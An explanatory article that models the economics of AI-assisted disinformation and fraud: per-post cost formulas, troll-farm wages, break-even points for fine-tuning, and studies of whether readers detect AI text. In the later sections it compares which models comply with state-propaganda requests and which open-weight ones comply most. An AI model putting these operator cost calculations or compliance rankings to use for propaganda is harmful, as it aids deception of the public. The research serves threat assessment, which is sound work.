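# The marginal cost of a convincing fabrication in AI misuse threat models

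## What is the marginal cost of a convincing fabrication, and why does it matter to forecasts of misuse?

The marginal cost of a convincing fabrication is the cost of producing one more piece of false content that a given audience will believe or act on, once the operation behind it is running. A fabrication is content made to pass for something it is not, such as a false news report, a cloned voice, a forged receipt or an invented person. Labour has been most of the cost for forgers and propagandists. Generative AI models, which produce text, images, sound and video on request, now do part of that labour, and many forecasts of AI misuse infer from the falling cost that harm will rise.

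Forecasts of misuse rest on a threat model, an explicit account of who might misuse a system, by what steps, at what cost and with what result. Threat modelling comes from cybersecurity and national security. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes its core as tracing a path from the AI model to the harmful outcome. The report was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' own threat models mostly concern dangers other than fabrication. The Forum reports an emerging consensus on weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and autonomous AI behaviour, and its list omits disinformation and ordinary fraud.

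### The price of one false story

The Wall Street Journal's *How I Built an AI-Powered, Self-Running Propaganda Machine for $105* (2024) gives real prices for producing false local news, such as a story about something a politician never did, published on a site that looks like a town newspaper. A journalist from NewsGuard, a company that tracks online misinformation, commissioned a password-protected site that imitated an Ohio newspaper and favoured one candidate in that year's Senate race. The developer charged $80, and the domain and hosting cost another $25. The journalist estimated running costs of about $5 a month for hosting and $3 or less for the language model, at 50 to 100 articles a day.

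The $105 is a fixed cost, which the operator pays once whether the site carries ten articles or ten thousand. The marginal cost is the model's fee for one more article, which is a fifth of a cent at $3 a month for 50 articles a day. The set-up adds 7 cents per article when spread over the first month's 1,500 articles, and little more than half a cent when spread over a year's output. Publishing more therefore lowers the average cost per article but not the marginal cost.

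Those prices are per article, and many of the articles were absurd. The site turned a Youngstown woman's obituary into praise for the candidate and called him a champion of high-school basketball without evidence. An operator who wants a believable site needs someone to check the articles before publication. Suppose an editor earns $6 an hour, spends two minutes on each article and can use one in four. Each usable article then takes eight minutes of reading, which costs 80 cents, while the model costs less than one cent. A current model would make fewer mistakes than the one behind the Ohio site, which would reduce the reading time. But as long as a person checks the articles, that person's wage is nearly all of the cost.

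Whether 80 cents is cheap depends on the counterfactual cost, which is what the same fabrication would have cost without AI. If a writer on the same wage needs an hour for the story, the counterfactual cost is $6 and the model saves $5.20. If the operator could instead copy an old article and change the names in five minutes, and the same readers would fall for it, the counterfactual cost is 50 cents and the model saves nothing. Before language models, fabrication could take a lot of labour. The Russian effort to interfere in the 2016 US presidential election relied on hundreds of people, according to *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

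The date of the comparison also matters. The Frontier Model Forum says developers can fix the baseline at some point in the past or ask what a new model adds to whatever is already available. A new language model saves a propagandist a great deal compared with the Russian staff of 2016, but it may save almost nothing compared with last year's open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. The Forum warns that a moving baseline allows "risk creep", in which increases that each look small add up to a large one.

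Uplift is the broader term for how much better, faster or cheaper someone does a harmful task with AI than with the means they already had. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define it against search engines, public documents and ordinary software, and propose measuring it as people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it. An operator who can produce ten believable stories a day by hand and forty with a model has an uplift of 4. If people cannot do the task at all without AI, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has created a new capability. This warning suits biological weapons better than news stories, because an operator who writes no Spanish could always hire someone who does. For most fabrications, the model changes the price of something operators could already get, which is a good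 reason to study that price.

Sources define "uplift" in conflicting ways, so readers should check what each one means by it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes three uses: RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK AI Safety Institute applies the term to bad actors performing harmful tasks, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the word, means the improvement of one model version over another.

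### Convincing to whom?

A fabrication is convincing when a specified audience, giving it a specified amount of scrutiny, believes it or acts on it. Suppose the false local story comes with a picture of a flooded town hall. Someone scrolling through a feed looks at the picture for a second and believes it. An insurer with a claim for the damage wants the original file, a date, repair estimates and perhaps a visit to the building, and the picture would need a good deal more work to pass that examination. The same image therefore has at least two costs, and a cost estimate is hard to use if it doesn't specify the audience.

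The same gap appears with forged receipts. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) cites 2025 reporting on a measurable rise in the use of AI-generated receipts in expense fraud, with receipts realistic enough that a quick look by a person is no longer a sufficient check. Companies have responded by examining the files' metadata and checking the claims against other records. A receipt that convinced an accounts clerk in 2023 may therefore be rejected by the same company today.

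The false story may also contain several fabrications, each with its own cost. Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) name these types in *Generative AI Misuse*. Inventing the event is falsification, copying a real newspaper's logo and layout is counterfeit, making up a reporter with a social media account is sockpuppeting, and adding a recording of the mayor's cloned voice is impersonation. Marchal and colleagues sorted 191 cases of misuse reported in the media between January 2023 and March 2024, and found that most relied on easily available tools and needed very little technical skill. Press reports favour cases that somebody noticed, so skilled and well-hidden work is probably under-represented.

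### Where the labour goes

Writing is one of several jobs that a deceiver must do or pay someone else to do. The table divides the work behind the false local story into six steps.

| Step | In the false local story | What a generative model contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Research on the target | Learning what worries people in the county and whom they trust | Faster reading, summary and translation |
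| Drafting | Writing the article and headline | Nearly all of the work |
| Selecting and correcting | Throwing out absurd articles, fixing names and places | Some of the work; the operator decides how far to trust it |
| Supporting evidence | A photograph, a quotation, a leaked letter | Most of the production, though less of what a careful check demands |
| Accounts and delivery | A site, accounts to share the story, people who see it | Site code and posts, but no ready audience |
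| Turning belief into money or votes | Advertising income, a donation, a voter who stays at home | Conversation with individual targets; the outcome rests with them |

*Interrupting the Chain* (2026) divides the process differently, adapting a five-stage scheme from cybersecurity: profiling targets, creating content, delivering it, affecting people's minds, and avoiding blame. Treating all content creation as a single stage is reasonable for planning defences, but estimating costs requires separating drafting, which has become almost free, from correcting, which has not.

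Practitioners who police abuse on online platforms think generative AI helps attackers partly by making it easier to combine tasks. In *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026), one of them pointed out that an operator who used to translate into one language at a time can now ask for ten at once. Another described chaining together text in ten languages, a website for each, and phone calls to bring people to the sites. But one interviewee complained that focusing on content misses what they saw as the larger problem, bots taking over entire social networks.

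If drafting accounts for a fifth of an operation's spending, a model that drafts for free cuts the total by at most a fifth. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), make a similar point about misuse in general: public harm often requires a chain of tasks, and a model helps with only some of them.

### The dispute over human labour

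The question of cost can be traced fairly precisely to 14 October 2020, when researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3, then the largest language model whose details were public. They met under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants report what people said but not who said it. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises the discussion. One participant doubted that the model posed a large disinformation risk, since photography and Photoshop had raised the same fears and had made the public warier. The summary also records the view that people might still produce disinformation more cheaply. Others thought automation much more cost-effective than training and paying human writers. Nobody had figures, but they agreed that someone should find out, and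 the summary's closing list of research questions includes how cheaply malicious actors could use language models "compared to alternative methods of achieving the same goals".

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, quoted the disagreement and tried to settle it with a cost model that includes both the language model's fee and a reviewer's time. An influence operation is an organised, covert attempt to sway opinion, often through fake accounts or fake news sites. Musser found only one earlier public attempt to model such operators' costs, and it mainly concerned deepfakes, which are AI-made audio, images or video that show real people doing or saying things they did not. The analysis covers only the cost of producing content, and Musser noted that some operations may spend more on maintaining fake accounts and finding channels.

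Ferrara opens a January 2026 paper by stating that generative AI produces text, images, audio and video that are "perceptually convincing at scale and at negligible marginal cost". Similar statements have become common. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a review of security threats, describes the cost of generating deepfakes as approaching zero. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (2025) is more careful, assigning a near-zero marginal cost to low-quality content that merely looks plausible and a high cost to verified, expert work. The paper assumes, but does not measure, that AI replaces workers in the first kind of production and makes them more useful in the second.

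Ferrara's claim doesn't settle the 2020 dispute, even if it is true. It is hard to fault as a description of what it costs to generate an item; the Ohio site was already paying a fraction of a cent per article in 2024. But the word "perceptually" limits the claim to content that looks or sounds real, and Ferrara's own example of receipts shows how much checking can remain after that. Ferrara also assumes the collapse in costs rather than measuring it, and illustrates the consequences with cases from public reporting. The workshop's participants were arguing about the broader question of how the cost of machine-made disinformation compares with that of a trained, paid staff, which depends on how much of the staff the operator still needs.

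### From cheap content to harm

Many forecasts move quickly from the cost of content to its consequences. Written out, the inference has three links:

1. Generative models make convincing fabrications cheaper.
2. Because they are cheaper, people make more of them.
3. More fabrications do more harm.

Ferrara relies on all three, arguing that falling costs bring in more adversaries, that these adversaries test thousands of variants of a message, and that the resulting volume overwhelms moderators and journalists. The argument is plausible, but each step is a separate empirical claim, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

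A model may not make a fabrication any cheaper, because making one without AI may already cost almost nothing. A cheap fake (misleading media made without AI), such as a real photograph of a flood in another country with a new caption, may support a false local story well enough. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes more generally that bad actors may already have tools that suit them better than a foundation model.

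Lower costs may also fail to produce more fabrications. Musser speculates that a propaganda bureaucracy that rewards departments for their headcount would have little interest in saving labour. Other deceivers need only one good fabrication. In January 2024, fraudsters used AI-generated participants in a video conference to obtain $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* mentions this incident directly before its remark about generation costs. Had the fake meeting cost $100,000 to stage, the fraud would still have returned 250 times the outlay. Cheap tools may have let more people attempt such a fraud, but they hardly affected whether it was worth attempting.

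The link between quantity and harm looks weakest for false local news stories. Cordeiro's *Micro-Targeted Pseudo-Local News* examined 2019 to 2024 content from Metric Media, a large American network of sites that imitate community newspapers. The network published a great deal of algorithmically generated material with a partisan agenda, but it drew limited engagement. This is some evidence against expecting influence to grow with output, although the material may have changed some minds without drawing many clicks or shares. Still, a single success may be enough. The Wall Street Journal article describes a content farm whose false report in November 2023, about the suicide of a nonexistent psychiatrist said to have treated Israel's prime minister, spread widely. Even if only one story in many thousands catches on, publishing more makes a success more likely.

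A way of keeping these claims apart already exists for cyber attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate expected yearly damage from four factors:

expected harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

Volume uplift is an increase in the number of attacks, and efficacy uplift is an increase in the chance that an attack works. Making false stories cheaper to produce mainly increases the number of attacks. If a propagandist publishes ten times as many stories but each is a tenth as likely to persuade anyone, perhaps because readers have grown tired of them, expected harm stays the same. For fraud, the chance of success is the chance that the target believes the lie multiplied by the conversion rate, the share of deceived targets who hand over what the fraudster wants.

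In the nine cyber scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled, no single factor dominated, and AI raised both the quantity and the quality of attacks. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. When nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI on one of the scenarios, they differed far more over quantities, such as how many people would attack and how often, than over probabilities. Part of this gap is mathematical, because probabilities, unlike quantities, cannot exceed one. The disagreement is still a difficulty for forecasts that start from falling production costs, because those forecasts have to predict how many people will try and how often.

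## How is the cost calculated when people and a language model write together?

Musser's cost model describes an operator who needs many short social media posts. Employees can write every post, or a language model can write them all with nobody reading the results. Employees can also prompt the language model, read each output, and either discard it or post it, perhaps after a light edit. In 2023 Musser expected most operators to choose this combined approach, since most campaigns depend on the quality and consistency of their posts.

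If an employee earns w dollars an hour and writes L posts in that hour, then

cost of a post by hand = w / L

With the language model, the same employee gets through αL outputs an hour. The review speed-up, α, is how many times faster a person can prompt for and check an output than write a post. Each output also costs IC, the inference cost, which is the price of running the language model once. Only a share p of the outputs is usable, and the operator pays for the discarded ones too, so

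cost of a post from a team = (w / (αL) + IC) / p

The team is cheaper than writing by hand when p is greater than 1/α + IC × L/w. At ordinary wages the last term is small, so as a rule of thumb the team is cheaper when α exceeds 1/p. An employee who checks six times as fast as they write can discard five outputs in six before the labour costs more than writing by hand.

The usable rate trades off against the review speed-up. A reviewer who repairs weak outputs gets more usable posts but works more slowly than one who only accepts or rejects them. Labour cost depends only on the product of the two, αp. Checking ten times as fast and keeping 40% of the outputs costs the same in wages as checking five times as fast and keeping 80%.

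### Wages from troll farms, speeds from programmers

| Input | Range | Midpoint | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage, w | $1.41 to $9.53 | $5.47 | Job advertisements and reporting on Russian operations |
| Posts written per hour, L | 5 to 25 | 15 | The same reporting |
| Review speed-up, α | 2 to 10 | 6 | Studies of programmers using AI |
| Inference cost per output, IC | $0.0006 to $0.024 | about $0.01 | OpenAI's and Cohere's prices in 2023, with an allowance for operators who run their own model |

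The wages and writing speeds come from three news reports about Russian troll farms, offices where staff post under invented identities. BuzzFeed News found advertisements from 2014 and 2015 in which the Internet Research Agency, a troll farm in St Petersburg, offered 40,000 roubles a month, or $2.86 to $9.53 an hour. The range is wide mainly because the rouble collapsed in late 2014. Figures in an earlier BuzzFeed article work out to $3.62 to $5.44 an hour at the same company, where staff running Twitter accounts had to post five or six times an hour. In 2022 a reporter from the Russian outlet Fontanka was offered a job by Cyber Front Z, a group that paid $1.41 to $2.78 an hour and expected 200 comments a shift, or 20 to 25 an hour.

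Musser lets wages and speeds vary independently, which mixes figures from two quite different jobs. A comment cost Cyber Front Z about 9 cents on Fontanka's figures, while a tweet cost the Internet Research Agency about 80 cents on the 2014 figures, so the midpoint of 36 cents matches neither operation. With α at 6, p at 0.75 and an inference cost of 1 cent, switching to a team of people and a language model would save Cyber Front Z about $600,000 over 10 million posts and the Internet Research Agency about $6 million.

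The range for α has a weaker basis. Nobody had measured how fast propagandists review AI text, so Musser estimated it from data on programmers. At Google, AI suggestions made coders about 6% more efficient, though they accepted only a quarter of them, which implies an α of about 4.3. A study of GitHub Copilot gives an α of 2.27 if coders used all its suggestions, and 9 to 10.5 if they accepted 22% to 25% of them, as coders elsewhere did.

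Evidence from coding may not apply well to propaganda, because a programmer can run a suggestion to see whether it works, while a troll-farm reviewer has to judge tone and plausibility by reading. Comments are short, however, and at the midpoints of both ranges a reviewer handles 90 outputs an hour, or one every 40 seconds, which seems comfortable for a couple of sentences. At the top of both ranges, the pace is 250 an hour, or one every 14 seconds, which is hardly enough time to write a prompt and check a name.

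An experiment by Noy and Zhang found that college-educated professionals took 37% less time over writing tasks with AI. Musser set it aside because it doesn't separate α from p, but the labour cost depends only on their product, and a 37% time saving implies an αp of about 1.6. With α at 6 and p at 0.75, the product is 4.5 and the labour saving is 78%. Short comments are probably quicker to check than the documents professionals write, so the true product for social media may well be higher than 1.6. For false news articles, 1.6 seems a more natural starting point.

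Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of inputs from these ranges. On average, the team cost the same as handwriting at a usable rate of 0.25 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.51). At a usable rate of 0.75, the operator saved about $3 million over 10 million posts (95% interval $430,000 to $9.4 million). Nearly all the uncertainty about the break-even point comes from α. Wages and writing speeds affect the size of the saving much more than the break-even point, and the inference cost has little effect on either.

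Few operations post on that scale. Musser estimated, from the size of the files Twitter released about operations it had removed, that actors linked to three countries (Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey) had each produced more than 10 million tweets. The files covered 2018 to 2021 with long gaps, so the true volumes were probably larger. But many of the Saudi tweets were automated posts of Quran verses, which a language model couldn't have made cheaper.

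In its plain-language summary of the research, CSET calls it "all but certain" that a well-run team would save a propagandist money on content. That conclusion is much less likely to be wrong than the $3 million figure, because it holds even if the labour saving is only the 37% that Noy and Zhang measured.

### The reviewer's wage as a floor

At the midpoint of every input, the costs come out as follows.

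| How the operator produces a post | Cost per post |
|---|---|
| By hand | 36 cents |
| Team, one output in four usable | 28 cents |
| Team, three outputs in four usable | 9.4 cents |
| Team, three in four usable, free inference | 8.1 cents |
| Team, every output usable | 7.1 cents |
| No reviewer, every output posted | 1 cent |

Free inference would save the team little more than a cent per post. If the language model cost nothing to run and never produced a bad output, the operator would still pay 6.1 cents a post for someone to read each one. Only lower wages or faster reading can reduce that cost. Without a reader, each post costs 1 cent, or 1.3 cents per usable post if a quarter of the posts are bad.

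Some published comparisons omit, without acknowledgment, the cost of having a person read the model's output. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) compares the price of ten articles a day from a Chinese content service, about $4,500 a month, with $0.30 for the same volume from Google's Gemini, or $9 if the operator rents a machine and runs an open-weight model. The $0.30 doesn't include anyone reading the articles. If checking and correcting them followed the midpoint α of 6 and three in four were usable, the month would cost about $1,000. The operator would still save more than three-quarters, but the ratio of the service's price to the operator's cost would fall from 15,000 to 4.5.

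An operator can also check only one output in ten, which brings the cost below 2 cents a post at the midpoints. But if a quarter of the outputs are bad, about 23% of the published posts would have failed a full review.

Whether skipping the review saves money depends on how much a bad post costs the operation. Reading an output costs 6.1 cents, so when one output in four is bad, skipping the review saves money if each bad post does less than about 24 cents of damage. When one in a hundred is bad, that threshold rises to about $6. Raising p from 0.75 to 1 directly saves the team only 2.4 cents per post, but a more reliable language model also weakens the case for employing a reviewer. A bad post may do no damage to a campaign that only wants to distract people or bury a topic, and Musser thought that full automation could already suit such a campaign in 2023.

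### When it pays to build a model

An operator may also pay a fixed cost to prepare a language model. The cheap option is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task. Musser prices this at $600, based on a 2023 project that brought an open model to about the level of GPT-3.5, and assumes that 85% of the outputs are usable. At the midpoints, the operator saves 28 cents a post compared with writing by hand and recovers the $600 after about 2,100 posts.

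The saving is far smaller when the alternative is another language model, because the operator pays reviewers either way. Musser compares the fine-tuned model with an equally good commercial one whose developer catches misuse once in a thousand outputs. Fine-tuning is cheaper beyond roughly 130,000 outputs, with an interval from 38,000 to 420,000.

Training a large model from scratch almost never pays. Musser supposes that spending $4.6 million, an estimate of what GPT-3 cost to train, raises the usable rate from 85% to 100%. At the midpoints, this saves just over 1 cent per post, so the investment pays off only after about 410 million posts, with an interval from 82 million to 1.1 billion. One study estimated that the Chinese government fabricated 448 million comments a year, but scattered officials wrote them, so no single office would have recovered the cost.

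The result changes if the new model needs no reviewer. It then saves about 7 cents a post compared with the fine-tuned model and its reviewers, and pays off after about 63 million posts. Musser estimates that it pays off after 10.7 million posts when compared with writing everything by hand.

Musser also warned that anyone who trained a private model risked wasting the money if developers released a suitable one in the meantime. Such models did appear. Olejnik (2025) notes in *AI Propaganda factories with language models* that by 2025 operators could download open-weight models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and even about a trillion. A well-funded operation can run one on its own machines without paying anything for training.

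### What the formula leaves out

Musser assumes that each post costs the same, however many are produced. In practice, α should rise as staff learn which prompts work, and p may fall as outputs become repetitive and reviewers reject more of them. A troll farm that pays monthly salaries also saves nothing when its staff finish early unless it dismisses some of them or gives them more to write.

Copied posts are harder to account for, because troll farms often paste the same text from many accounts, and a pasted post costs next to nothing. Musser argues that the staff quotas behind L already include pasted posts, so w/L is a fair average. That is reasonable for the average cost, but the marginal cost of another copy is still close to zero, and no language model can undercut it. A language model can instead vary the text, which makes coordinated accounts harder to spot.

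Variety is one of several gains in quality that the formula leaves out. Operators writing in a foreign language have given themselves away with stilted phrasing and idioms that make no sense in translation, and language models make fewer of these mistakes. An operator who counted the cost per person persuaded might prefer a team of people and a model even if its posts were no cheaper. The formula therefore probably understates a language model's value to a propagandist.

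Leaving out the cost of accounts has the opposite effect, making the percentage saving look larger. Musser assumes an established operation that already has its accounts. If maintaining them added 50 cents to the cost of each post, cutting the cost of writing from 36 cents to 9 would reduce the total by less than a third.

The usable rate depends on the task as well as the language model. A model that writes acceptable comments nine times in ten may do much worse with long articles, so a break-even point calculated for tweets may not hold for false news sites.

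### What has changed by 2026

Inference has become cheaper, but how much cheaper depends heavily on the model. Musser used GPT-4's price of $60 per million tokens (the word fragments by which companies charge for text) and assumed 40 tokens a post, which comes to 0.24 cents a post. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, lists the top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at $40 per million output tokens, or 0.16 cents a post. The small model, GPT-6 Luna, costs 50 cents per million, or 0.002 cents a post. Replacing the 2023 midpoint of 1 cent with Luna's price lowers the team's cost from 9.4 cents to 8.1, the same as if inference were free.

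Using the best available model can raise the cost. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the newest models are larger and reason at length before answering. If GPT-6.2 Astra used 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each post, an output would cost about 4 cents and the team's post nearly 14 cents. The operator would gain little from the extra spending unless the added reasoning replaced some of the reviewing.

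Cheap inference makes more difference where wages are very low. *Tailored Truths* (2025) cites reporting that trafficking victims forced to run scams in Myanmar receive the equivalent of $2.13 an hour, and gives two other hourly wages for scam or influence work, 50 and 80 cents. A worker who earns 50 cents an hour and writes 15 posts in that time costs the operator 3.3 cents a post. With a team of such workers, almost half of the language model's outputs would have to be usable before it saved the operator money at the 2023 midpoint for inference cost, compared with one in six at Luna's price.

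Usable rates now vary widely between models, largely because some refuse the requests. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked 17 models for social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked sources, phrasing each request in four ways. The share of responses that repeated or strengthened the claim ranged from 9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91% for Ministral 14B. With those shares as p and the other inputs at their midpoints, a post costs 79 cents with Haiku, more than twice the cost of a person writing it without a model, and 8 cents with Ministral.

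The 79-cent figure is too high because the formula allots a refusal as much review time as a finished post, though a reviewer can dismiss a refusal at a glance. The 8-cent figure may be too low because a model can comply and still write something clumsy. Quelle and colleagues did not test whether the posts would persuade anyone. The three Ministral models also added harmful details in 62% to 67% of responses, which an operator with a fixed story might have to cut. Still, an operator can choose the most compliant model. The Ministral models are open-weight, and even the smallest, with 3 billion parameters, complied 88% of the time.

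The largest change since 2023 is that software can do some of the reviewing. Olejnik had four small language models write 11,520 replies to online debates in the voices of eight invented people, such as a sarcastic far-right commenter. A separate run of a language model scored each reply for style, tone and political stance without human involvement. The median scores were between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5, and the scoring model detected no refusals.

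This arrangement used ten scoring calls for each reply. At the 2023 midpoint of 1 cent a call, those calls would have cost 10 cents, more than the 6.1 cents for a human reader. At Luna's prices, ten calls that each read 500 tokens and wrote 100 would cost a tenth of a cent. Cheaper inference therefore saves little for a team with a human reviewer, but it has made automatic review far cheaper than human review.

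Olejnik's experiment shows that such a system can run on ordinary computers, but it is much weaker evidence that the system catches what a person would catch. Nobody compared the scores with human judgements, and the scoring model was also one of the four models that wrote the text. Some of the replies didn't follow even simple instructions. Depending on the model, between 3% and 25% of direct replies to a post came within a fifth of the requested length. The stronger agents of late 2026 would presumably do better, but estimating a usable rate for unreviewed propaganda requires people to judge the results.

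At least one real campaign seems to have published text that nobody had read carefully. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) finds leaked prompts, repetitive wording and signs of authorship by a Llama 3 family model in articles from Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation. A reviewer spending 40 seconds on each article would probably have noticed a stray prompt. The operators saved that labour but left researchers evidence of how they had produced the text.

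Other operators may keep people involved for reasons other than checking. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", in which real supporters approve AI-written messages and post them from their own verified accounts. Recruiting supporters costs more than running bots, but it may help the operator avoid regulatory action. Musser's formula includes people only as writers and reviewers, so the extra expense would appear to bring no benefit.

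## How much human editing does AI-written propaganda need?

Musser took the review speed-up from studies of programmers and did not set a value for the usable rate. Later experiments give a fair idea of the usable rate for political text but very little evidence about the speed-up. The usable rate depends on what the operator needs the text to do. Researchers have tested three standards, often without separating them: whether readers think a person wrote the text, whether they believe its claim, and whether it changes their opinion of a policy or a politician.

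Readers may believe a story even if they recognise a chatbot's prose, and passing as human doesn't make a text persuasive. Unedited AI text now passes as human with most casual readers. In 2021, unedited AI articles could already make people believe obscure claims. The evidence that AI can change opinions is strongest for live chatbot conversations, which nobody can edit, and comes mostly from policy arguments rather than fabrications.

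### GPT-3 against real propaganda

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared articles written by GPT-3 with articles written by propagandists. They took six short English articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3 write three articles on each topic. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 Americans about each article's main claim, such as that Western sanctions had led to a shortage of medical supplies in Syria. Each respondent judged four claims without reading anything about them and two after reading an article on each.

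| What respondents had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 with edited prompts | 46.4% |
| GPT-3 with edited prompts, best of three articles | 52.7% |

Most of the six statements tested are claims of fact, so the experiment mainly measures belief, although Goldstein and colleagues call the result persuasion. Unedited GPT-3 articles had 83% of the effect of the real propaganda. A person who read the 18 articles found two that didn't make the intended claim, which gives a usable rate of 0.89. Without those two, the difference between GPT-3 and the real propaganda was not statistically significant. But the check was not strict, and at least one article that passed it convinced significantly fewer people than the original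 did.

Having a fluent English speaker tidy the prompts given to GPT-3 raised agreement by about three points over the raw output. This editing is also close to a one-time task, since one edited prompt can be used for any number of articles on the same topic.

Choosing the best of three articles adds to the marginal cost because someone has to read all three each time. Selection raised agreement by another six percentage points, but the "best" article was the one that scored highest in the survey itself. An editor who had to choose before publication would sometimes choose wrongly, and part of the winner's lead must have been luck. Selection can still be worthwhile when the audience is large. At six points, reading two extra drafts gains about 60 more people who agree if the article has a thousand readers, but probably none if it has ten.

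Matching the propagandists was not especially hard, since only 38.7% of respondents found the original articles trustworthy and about half thought them well written. Respondents answered straight after reading, and the survey did not measure whether the belief lasted. Still, the experiment shows that a model now six years old could match the propagandists with very little help.

### Refusals and softened claims

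A current model should seldom miss the point of a 300-word article. Other failures have become more important, and they vary by model.

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute sent 2,200 requests for false voting information and made-up news about British MPs to 13 models released between 2019 and 2024. They report in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* that only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro refused more than a tenth of the requests in any category. Those three refused requests for a right-wing voice more often than requests for a left-wing one, and models that refused the malicious requests generally refused some harmless election questions too. The five oldest models seldom refused, but they produced more than four-fifths of the incoherent or evasive answers.

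By 2026 some models had started to comply with requests for propaganda but often weakened or disputed the claim, which made their posts less useful to a propagandist. In the tests by Quelle and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a social media post every time, but it kept the state-linked claim at full strength in 44.5% of its responses and softened it in another 35.4%. It also pointed out in 62.5% of its responses that the claim was false or doubtful. Claude Opus 5 produced a post in 55.8% of cases but kept the claim at full strength in 13.2%.

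A reviewer takes longer to reject a softened post than a refusal, because they have to read the post to notice what is wrong. Operators who published such output unread would spread many posts correcting their own story. With these models, unlike the compliant open-weight ones, a propagandist needs an editor mainly to undo the effects of the developer's precautions.

### Can readers tell?

The Turing researchers also asked 2,340 people in Britain to judge whether content was written by a human or an AI. Each participant saw profiles, posts, replies and the openings of news articles from one model, mixed with an equal number written by another research team. For nine of the 13 models, participants judged more than half of the AI items to be human-written. The share was 62% for Llama 3 and 59% for Gemini 1.0 Pro, both higher than the average for the items that humans had written.

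Local detail was harder to fake. Averaged over the models, the share judged to be human-written was 53% for left-wing content accusing an MP of misusing campaign funds, and 44% when Londoners judged content about a changed date for local elections. Still, the result gives some support to the researchers' decision to leave the reviewer out of their cost comparison, though only for an operator who only needs the text to look human.

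*Interrupting the Chain*, from August 2026, tested separately whether people could tell who or what wrote a news fragment and whether they could tell if it was true. Its 504 participants were better at identifying fake news (68.1% of the time) than AI-written fragments (58.4%). Those who took more than 34 seconds over a fragment got its origin right 56.4% of the time, while faster answers were right only 47.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Both figures are below the 58.4% average, which covers only AI-written text, so all three are best treated as rough.

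Participants also got worse at judging fake news as they tired. Their accuracy fell from 71.2% over the first ten fragments to 60.9% over the third ten, while their accuracy on origin stayed at about 56%. The researchers present this decline as exploratory because their analysis doesn't account for differences between participants or for dropouts. If the decline is real, people might believe a flood of mediocre fabrications more readily than a few, which would be a reason to spend less on editing.

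Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), who also ran the 504-person study, answer no to the question in their title, *Can Humans Tell?*, but their data can't support that answer. About 98% of the texts were machine-written, so only around 46 of the 2,318 ratings would have concerned human writing. That total also conflicts with the paper's statement that 1,054 participants each rated at least five texts, which would make more than 5,000 ratings. Both studies used models no newer than GPT-4o, so they provide little evidence about the text an operator could produce today.

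*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on newer models. In its experiments, 3,824 people saw two answers to a question about a short story, one from a person and one from a GPT model, and had to pick out either the human's or the machine's. On a scale where zero is guessing, people who looked for the human's answer scored 1.10 against GPT-4 and 0.27 against GPT-5. The GPT-5 score corresponds to being right roughly 55% to 58% of the time. People who looked for the machine's answer did better, scoring 1.36 against GPT-4 and 0.77 against GPT-5. The answers were not political, and the task was probably easier than spotting AI-written propaganda on social media, where readers rarely have a human version to compare with.

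Readers are no better at recognizing AI writing when the AI reworks a person's text. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Gemma model rewrite six posts from before 2020. The 214 participants judged authorship with 49% accuracy and, on average, trusted the rewritten posts as much as the originals. They gave higher trust ratings to the version in which the model had added a new idea, although they had no way to verify the addition.

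All of this concerns ordinary readers, but people who often write with AI may be harder to fool. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), five people with long experience of writing with AI caught 92.7% of AI articles and mistook only 3.3% of human ones for AI. Four people without that experience did little better than chance. Five is a tiny sample, but it shows that the articles contained signs of AI writing that experienced users could recognise. Expertise in the subject seems to help less. In one experiment listed in the review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 German university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic passages.

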